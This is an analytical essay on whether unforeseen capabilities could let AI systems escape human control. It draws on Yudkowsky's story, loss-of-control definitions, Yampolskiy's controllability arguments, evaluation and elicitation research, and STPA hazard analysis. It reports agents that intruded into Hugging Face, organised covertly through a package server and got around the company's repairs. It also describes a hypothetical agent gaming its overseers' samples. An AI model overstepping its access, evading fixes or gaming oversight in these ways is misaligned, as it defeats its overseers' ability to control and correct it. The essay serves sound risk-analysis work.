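Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made the case in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. He imagines a world in which the average person is about as clever as today's gifted minority. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and the changes spell out a binary message. It stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, and a similar one arrives ten years later. Scientists work out that the messages are pictures of objects in a universe with different physics, and by the fifth picture they can predict nearly everything they receive.

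After thousands of years, people realise that the senders are running our universe as a simulation, and that the senders are slow and not very bright. People study the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and persuade them to grant access to their internet. They break into computers there and pay someone to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for the people but three days for the senders, who never suspect anything. The people think about 60 billion times faster than the senders.

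In the story, the people represent an AI and the senders represent its makers. A reader who sides with the people can easily believe they would find options the senders had missed.

Yudkowsky was answering the objection that a mind can deduce only so much from limited data. He accepts that, on average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of what the observer still considers possible, so singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 bits. But a single picture in the story contains over four million bits, even if many are redundant. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

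That qualification is important, because thinking of a theory is much easier than confirming it. Near the Earth's surface, the size of relativistic effects is roughly

GM / (rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. For an apple that falls one metre, Newton's theory and Einstein's would differ by less than a nanometre, which no webcam can detect. A machine that wanted to exploit an unfamiliar effect would usually have to test whether the effect was real. Layzell's search could skip the theory because the board tested every candidate for it.

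The people in the story have access to the senders' world as well as intelligence. The senders teach them to signal back, connect them to a network, and have laboratories that will make substances to order. Yudkowsky shows how a cleverer party might use such access, but he assumes that it has the access. This assumption is not far-fetched, since AISI gave its agents internet access.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without foreseeing its moves.

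### What counts as losing control

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures people use to control them, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer events themselves. Unforeseen capabilities matter mainly for the active kind, because the passive kind could happen even if people knew exactly what their systems can do.

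The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that by this standard some AI systems may already be out of control. To sort out such differences, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They propose three degrees:

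- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, but people can still do it.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

They put the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, the cheapest would cost about $30 billion, and four end in human extinction.

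Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they estimate both from the same economic cost, so their chart cannot separate a brief disaster from a minor nuisance that nobody can stop. A nearly harmless program that survived every attempt to delete it would be a complete failure of control, even though its economic cost would be low.

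OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents in July, so the intrusion into Hugging Face fits the European definition. It does not fit Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the company regained control within days. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the intrusion was a deviation, unless it cost more than $1.4 billion. The serious dispute is therefore whether unforeseen capabilities could lead to bounded or strict loss of control.

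### Conditions besides capability

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list more specific conditions, including persistence and weak safeguards. They stress that a disaster would not always require all of them, because a person could misuse a system that has little autonomy.

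A harmful tendency can come from a badly chosen goal or from a wrong lesson in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin which was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A simple inequality also lends some support to the idea of convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Let V(π) be the value of a strategy π by the system's own standard, Π₁ the set of strategies it has now, and Π₂ a larger set that includes all of Π₁. Then

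max V(π) over Π₂ ≥ max V(π) over Π₁,

since the system can always fall back on its old options. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why this proves little about a particular machine. Getting new options may cost time or provoke a reaction, and a trained system may not pick the best strategy available to it.

Access means the tools and connections through which a system can act. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. Designers control access by deciding what to connect to a system. An unforeseen affordance is dangerous because it gives the system access they did not account for.

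Persistence means that the system or its effects continue despite attempts to stop them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control. They also reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. OpenAI's agents have since worked together for days, but they stopped when the company shut them down.

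Finally, loss of control requires the human response to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a machine from stopping the process it has started, which may continue through other computers or through people who have already acted on its output. A company may also have no other way to run an essential service, which would give it a strong reason not to switch the system off even though it has the right to. An automatic limit can avoid these problems by cutting off a program even before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

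Any single route to loss of control is less likely because it requires several conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that capability, tendency, access, persistence and a failed response each have a probability of one half, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all five is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. But there may be many routes. With 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one led to loss of control would be 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. Routes are rarely independent, however. If all 20 required the same system to have the same harmful tendency, the chance would be about 36%, and better training could make all of them less likely at once. An unforeseen capability adds routes that nobody has counted, so it raises the overall chance by an unknown amount.

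### Fragile tricks and blind searches

The evolved circuits are weak evidence for the fifth premise, partly because they were fragile. A machine would not stay out of control for long if it could evade control only on one particular chip at one temperature.

A fragile capability can still have lasting effects. For example, an agent that uses a short-lived flaw to create an administrator account can keep using the account after someone fixes the flaw. The objection therefore applies much less to a capability that has to work only once than to one that must keep working.

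Evolved tricks also took many trials to find, which would help defenders. Thompson's search tested about 250,000 candidates. If an attack on a real server took that many attempts, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm, defenders would get about 250 alarms before it succeeded. An attacker could avoid this by practising on a copy of the server or by working out the flaw from its code. Alarms also help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI's staff let the agents' tests continue after an alarm in June.

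Blind search does not plan, and Layzell's also faced no opponent. The computers in his laboratory did not change their signals to disrupt the radio, whereas people would try to stop an AI system that threatened their control. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the ability to anticipate such resistance as a separate requirement from technical skill. The radio is not evidence of that ability, so anyone who defends the fifth premise needs evidence from systems that plan. OpenAI's agents provide a little evidence because they got around the company's repairs to its package server, although a repaired server does not respond as an opponent would.

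### Unexpected does not mean unacceptable

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an unexpected strategy may be acceptable. Layzell's NOT gate improved because it used switches as resistors, and half of his oscillator runs succeeded by a method he could not explain.

An inequality in their paper shows when people can safely accept surprises. Let S(π) be the score that a strategy π receives and H(π) its value by the standards people really care about, both on the same scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any available strategy. If s is the strategy with the highest score and h is the one people would value most, then

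H(h) ≤ S(h) + ε ≤ S(s) + ε ≤ H(s) + 2ε.

Choosing by score therefore leaves people at most 2ε worse off than the best strategy would, however strange the winning strategy is. If ε is small, they do not need to foresee the strategy.

The limit is hard to guarantee because it must hold for every available strategy, including those nobody has imagined. A score may agree closely with people's judgement on every example they have checked and still be badly wrong about an unfamiliar one. In Layzell's experiment, a radio could score about 3 and be worth nothing to him as an oscillator, so ε was almost as large as the whole scale. The guarantee is also useless if H itself omits something important. This objection narrows the argument to surprises that the score misjudges, which are the cases people were already worried about.

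### The appeal to unknown abilities

Someone who believes that a superintelligence would find a way around any safeguard can answer every proposal by saying that it will do something people have not thought of. This is hard to refute because it fits any evidence. One could equally say that unknown abilities will help people detect misbehaviour, or that an AI system built to watch other systems will discover unforeseen defences. An appeal to the unknown gives no reason to prefer either conclusion if it supports both equally well.

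Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chess is the best reply, because it shows that people can predict a winner without predicting the moves. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score E is 0.99. Calculating it doesn't require knowing any of the moves.

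The chess forecast is reliable because it rests on many earlier games with the same rules and equal pieces. No such record exists for contests between an AI system and the people who own its hardware, and the sides may start very unequally. A grandmaster who began with only a king would lose to most club players. The chess example therefore shows that it can be rational to predict defeat without knowing how it will happen, but it does not supply the evidence needed to predict that people would lose to an AI system.

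Narrower contests could supply some evidence. Researchers can count how often a model gets out of a given sandbox that skilled people have tried to secure, and compare the number from one model to the next. Defenders of the prediction could make it testable by saying which results would count against it. Unless they do, the objection seriously weakens the argument.

### Physical limits and human permission

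Physics completely rules out some routes to loss of control, since even a very clever machine can't run a modern processor on stray radio waves. But Yudkowsky argues in *That Alien Message* that people tend to assume a limit must be a modest one. He gives the example of a supernova, which has limited power but would still kill someone wearing a flame-retardant suit.

He is right that a limit need not be low. But people can calculate the limit for many physical quantities. These calculations can rule out particular routes to loss of control, especially those that need a lot of energy or very fine measurements. They hardly help rule out a stolen password, because a password holds perhaps a hundred bits of information.

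Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is different from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people could let AI systems become more capable while limiting the systems' power. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that a system's practical influence depends on its autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination with others, as well as on its cognitive abilities. A model that is harmless in an isolated test may be dangerous when connected to critical equipment, and a mediocre system may be dangerous if enough people depend on it.

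This objection shows that an unforeseen capability does not directly imply loss of control. A model that turns out to be unexpectedly good at chemistry does not gain access to a laboratory as a result. The objection is less convincing for unforeseen affordances, because people limit a system's power by deciding what it can access, and they can only decide about things they have noticed. For example, when OpenAI gave its agents access to a package server, it also gave them an unforeseen way to organise.

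The outcome in that case still depended largely on human decisions about safeguards and logins, and such decisions may become more permissive. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in more critical settings, with wider access and fewer approvals. If so, a defender of the argument could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction and still expect more capable systems to gain more power, because people would give it to them.

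### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the opposite view in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, whatever precautions they take, and complains that researchers had assumed the problem was solvable without proving it. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

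Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. As control moves from explicit to delegated, the car becomes less likely to carry out a foolish order, and the passenger has less say. He concludes that people can trade control for safety but can never be certain of having both.

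His formal argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, then obeying the order breaks it, and so does disobeying it. This shows only that some orders contradict themselves. An officer who gave a soldier the same order would not lose command of the army. Safety depends on whether an AI follows orders that it could follow, such as an order to stop.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could predict all of its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof still allows a person to predict some of the decisions, as a weak chess player can predict that a master will take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict such a system better than chance.

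Alfonseca and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy quotes, give a more rigorous result. Suppose a test could always determine whether a program would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a second program that runs T and then does something harmful if T finishes. Testing the second program would show whether T finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the harm test cannot exist.

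The theorem applies to a test that must give the right answer about every possible program. A cautious operator could run only programs that a simpler test had shown to be safe, though this would mean rejecting many harmless ones. Developers can also try to build a system whose safety they can check, instead of having to judge arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy doubts that they will. He estimates that about 100 of 10,000 people at a major machine-learning conference attend its safety workshop. Even if those 100 were ten times as productive as the rest, he puts the chance that the first human-level AI would come from someone who designed it for safety at only about 9%. But workshop attendance doesn't reliably predict who will build such a system or how.

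He also draws on Ashby, who argued in the 1950s that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In Ashby's simplest case, 100 disturbances and 10 responses leave at least 10 different outcomes, so the regulator cannot hold the result constant. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a mind with a far greater range than their own. But the calculation assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes. That is not true of a fuse, which turns every dangerous surge into the same result, a dead circuit. An off switch does the same for many kinds of misbehaviour, if it works and somebody uses it in time. A regulator with few responses can therefore stop a system, though it cannot steer it precisely.

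Yampolskiy also reports opposing opinions. Baumann put the chance of aligning AI at least narrowly with its operators' goals at about 80%, partly because designers can shape an AI's internal structure and need only one method that works. Yampolskiy fairly replies that such figures are personal opinions. But his own proofs are about certainty, and engineers control aircraft and power stations without it. He answers that partial safety is not enough when a single failure could destroy humanity. That is a reason to demand very low risk from such a system, but it does not show that the risk must be high or that an unforeseen capability would cause the failure.

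### What a defender still has to show

Someone who argues that an unforeseen capability would lead to loss of control can be expected to explain which systems would tend to use it, what access they would use, how they would keep operating despite attempts to stop them, and why people would notice too late. They can't be expected to name the capability itself, because it would then be foreseen. The Hugging Face incident is real evidence about tendency and access, but weak evidence about persistence. Its evidence about the human response is mixed, because OpenAI missed several warnings but regained control once it investigated.

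Stix and colleagues describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, and they doubt that anyone could guarantee that neither will occur. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. If they are right, unforeseen capabilities increase the danger, because society could enter the vulnerable state without knowing it.

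Their conclusion depends on the danger lasting. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the annual risk started at 1% but halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 18%. Anyone defending the conclusion therefore has to show that new models will bring new unforeseen capabilities at least as fast as people learn to contain the old ones. This can happen for a while, as it did with computer memory, where researchers kept finding new forms of disturbance after manufacturers claimed to have fixed the first.

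## Can testing or design guard against a capability nobody has thought of?

If new models keep bringing unforeseen capabilities, developers need ways to find them early or to make them harmless without finding them. Developers can test each model before release, but somebody has to choose the task, the conditions and the scoring rule for every test. A model that fails has failed only that task under those conditions, and the result gives no information about tasks nobody set. The scoring rule can also mislead, as it did when Layzell's fitness function gave high scores to radios.

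Developers can try to test more thoroughly, test abilities in combination, work backwards from the outcomes they want to avoid, or restrict what a system can use.

### Giving the model a better chance

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of in a test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR in which the elicitation method affected performance on some agent tasks much more than the model version did.

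Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use in one attempt, and a model can score low because it reaches the cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of raising the cap. They gave five sets of hard tasks to six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and it summarised its earlier work whenever the record grew too long. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

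They then calculated the average score at every possible budget. If attempt i first reached its best score sᵢ after using κᵢ tokens, the average at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where N is the number of attempts and the last term is 1 if the attempt got there within the budget and 0 if it did not. The table compares the usual budget in published tests with the largest budget the team tried.

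| Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

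The mathematics result is imprecise. The team used only 12 problems, so the gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and it varied widely between models. The medical result shows that a larger budget does not always help.

The small gain on TerminalBench does not mean that the models had reached their limit, because the largest budget was less than one and a half times the usual one. To check for a limit, McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply the score was still rising at the cap:

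g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Here g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rose from 40% to 42% the last time the number of tokens doubled, g would be about 6.6. All six models were still gaining more than one point per tenfold increase on TerminalBench, so their scores were lower bounds.

Models also gained more from answering repeatedly when they were told whether they were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Few users have someone who already knows the answer and can check the model's work. The team also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the task sets. Their figures therefore show what a model can achieve with help, which is usually more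 than it would achieve unaided.

### Why the longest tasks suffer most

A fixed budget is hardest on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is roughly

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ,

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

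The token budget also greatly changes the overall estimate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget understates newer models' abilities by more.

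The number of tokens needed grows quickly as testing becomes more thorough. In earlier work on hacking, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds three percentage points, adding 15 points would take five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens.

Evaluators can also train a model to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of gpt-oss, done before OpenAI released the model's weights for anyone to download. The researchers trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both remained less capable than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in these fields.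 The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a stricter test than asking the unmodified model questions, but it still covered only two fields. Testing also has no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that someone can always find another way to improve a model's performance, and that a technique discovered after release may reveal that the safeguards were too weak. It suggests matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but doesn't specify how much effort that is. AISI adds that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

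Elicitation can reveal that a model is better at a task than its first score suggested, but it can't reveal a skill that no task requires. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) addresses this by having a "scientist" model invent open-ended tasks. Another model attempts them, and a model scores the attempts. The method found thousands of abilities and failures, and people who checked the automated scores largely agreed with them.

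That means a person no longer has to write the list, but the scientist model can propose only tasks it can generate. If both models learned from similar text, they may well share blind spots. The method is better suited to finding a surprising skill at puzzles than a surprising use for a package server, because a server's unplanned uses depend on the model's environment.

### Testing abilities in combination

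A developer could measure each of a model's abilities accurately and still miss what those abilities make possible together, as OpenAI did with its agents' skills at hacking and writing messages.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how well existing research covers the abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control. They took eight such properties from the literature and assessed 19 studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 assessments. Three of the researchers independently judged each one on three kinds of validity:

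- Construct validity is whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure.
- Content validity is whether it covered the whole of that property.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The researchers settled each rating by majority vote, as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". If a study received even one "insufficient", they classed its evidence as speculative. Otherwise, they classed the property as highly plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the result, if most ratings were "reasonable", and as weakly so if most were "proceed with caution". They then combined the studies of each property.

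| Property | Assessments | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a faulty score) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
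| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. The researchers doubt that any study of the most dangerous properties could safely earn one, because the most realistic test of whether a model can escape would be to let it try. The ratings also depend on how strict the judges are, and more lenient scoring would move situational awareness from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

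The review stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026. Those incidents include agents discussing how an automated scorer would read their records. This is relevant to the review's rating of situational awareness, although an incident without experimental controls might not have scored well for validity either.

Uuk and colleagues found that researchers mostly test these properties one at a time, although the properties may depend on one another. For example, a model cannot deliberately do badly in a test unless it recognises that it is being tested. Harmless skills such as web search may also make a dangerous property more effective. Testing each property separately could understate the risk if they reinforce one another, or overstate it if a real system would need several that rarely occur together to be dangerous. The review does not calculate an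 overall probability because nobody has validated a model of how the properties combine.

Eight properties form only 28 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible and would catch some dangerous combinations of known abilities. But the list of properties comes from published threat models, and the review deliberately excludes systems that are unpredictable but don't seek power. It would therefore not cover an agent that caused harm by using its surroundings in an unlisted way, without trying to resist control.

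### Starting from the outcome

Hazard analysis can avoid part of this problem, because engineers can often name the outcome they fear without knowing what would cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety-critical engineering that treats accidents as failures of control, including accidents in which every part works as intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI. It has four steps:

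1. Identify the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. Work out how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it unnecessarily, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Describe scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action.

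Their example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any plan for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

In the control structure, human overseers read samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it reacts to, or withdraw it. One unsafe control action is failing to correct or withdraw an agent that has become inadequate.

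In the fourth step, the analysts ask why the overseers might fail to do this. In one scenario, the agent gained an ability during development that nobody noticed, so the overseers keep using an outdated picture of it. The same thing could happen if the suspects adopted a new code. In another scenario, the agent can predict which conversations the overseers will sample and performs well only on those, much as Ofria's digital organisms did in his tests. The analysts can see that the overseers need a way to find out when their picture is wrong, even if they can't name the new ability.

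A rough calculation shows how demanding that need is. Suppose one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains a missed threat and the overseers read 1,000 at random. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

If the agent can predict the sample, the chance may be close to zero. The designers could conclude that sampling is inadequate no matter how honest the agent is, and that they should rely more on other sources.

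At Three Mile Island, the same questions might have drawn attention to the indicator light, which showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. STPA is most useful for weaknesses like this, where people depend on feedback that can be wrong. It would have been less likely to reveal the message board on OpenAI's server, because the analysts would first have had to include the server in their diagram as a link between agents. The diagram drawn in the second step is another list that can be incomplete.

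Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. They cite a study by Mylius in which STPA found causes that less structured methods may miss, but they did not themselves compare it with other methods. Their analysis covers one simple arrangement, with people controlling a process that contains AI, and leaves out interactions between several agents. They regard its use for much more capable systems as an open question.

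### Varying the conditions

Designers can also try to prevent a search from relying on accidental features of its surroundings. Thompson planned to do this after his tone discriminator turned out to depend on its temperature and position on the chip. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips of the same model at once, so the search would take no longer than before. The chips would come from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary.

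Thompson had some reason to expect this to work. The original circuit had worked at the temperatures its ancestors had been exposed to, and the population had adapted quickly to a new part of the chip. But he warned that "success is not certain", because the search could not include every combination of conditions.

The result would also depend on how he combined the scores. A circuit that worked perfectly on nine chips and failed completely on the tenth would score 0.9 out of 1 under a simple average, but zero if only its worst result counted. Counting only the worst result penalizes dependence on particular chips more severely, but it also gives less credit for partial progress, which his earlier searches had needed.

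Varying the test or training conditions can remove a dependence that nobody has identified. If Layzell had tested each circuit in several buildings, the radio signals would have changed without his having to think of radio. Using ten circuit boards on the same bench would probably not have helped, because they would all have picked up signals from the same computers. Similarly, an agent trained to collect a coin is less likely to learn to go to a fixed place instead if the coin moves during training.

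But this method removes only tricks that fail when conditions change. A trick that works on all ten chips keeps its high score, so the search will favour it over more fragile ones. The unforeseen capabilities that remain could be fewer but more reliable, which matters because fragility is one reason to doubt that the evolved circuits were dangerous.

### Restricting what a system can use

A designer can guard against an unforeseen capability by removing a resource it depends on. An agent without internet access can't misuse any website, including those its developers have never heard of. For the same reason, a short list of permitted connections is safer than a long list of forbidden ones.

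Bird and Layzell point out that constraining evolved circuits makes them easier to understand but gives up the advantages of unconventional design, including the chance of finding a novel sensor. Requiring a clock, for example, would have ruled out the circuit that Thompson found. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for new kinds of circuit would lose the main benefit, but the owner of a power station might accept that loss to avoid unexpected behavior.

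The choice is harder with AI agents, because people want agents to solve problems in ways nobody specified. Removing OpenAI's package server would have prevented the message board but also made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Separate logins would have interfered less with the agents' work, but the agents might still have found another channel through a server they all used.

A restriction can also fail in a way its designers did not foresee, as the separation between rows of computer memory did. A formal proof applies to the real system only to the extent that its model of the system is accurate. Still, restrictions protect against more of the capabilities nobody has thought of than testing does, because they don't depend on anyone thinking of the right task to test.

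### What the rules require

Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. The code's definition of loss of control starts from an outcome, as STPA does, and gives examples of possible causes, such as deception and self-replication. A capability it doesn't name would still fall within the definition if it had the same result, but the definition alone would not make anyone look for it.

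OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds by field. Wallace and colleagues trained their versions of gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the model with the framework's "High" levels for those two fields. Thresholds make a company's commitments easier to check, because outsiders can ask for the results. But OpenAI could not have learned from a threshold for hacking skill that its agents would organise through file names.

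Government bodies also look for different risks. According to Uuk and colleagues, South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring systems after release and reporting incidents, which can reveal a capability nobody had thought of once a system has used it. They caution that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents or recover from them. For milder ones, a rule could require developers to explain any unexpected behaviour before continuing. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, about six weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. Such a rule would have helped then only if the team had recognised that the messages needed explaining.
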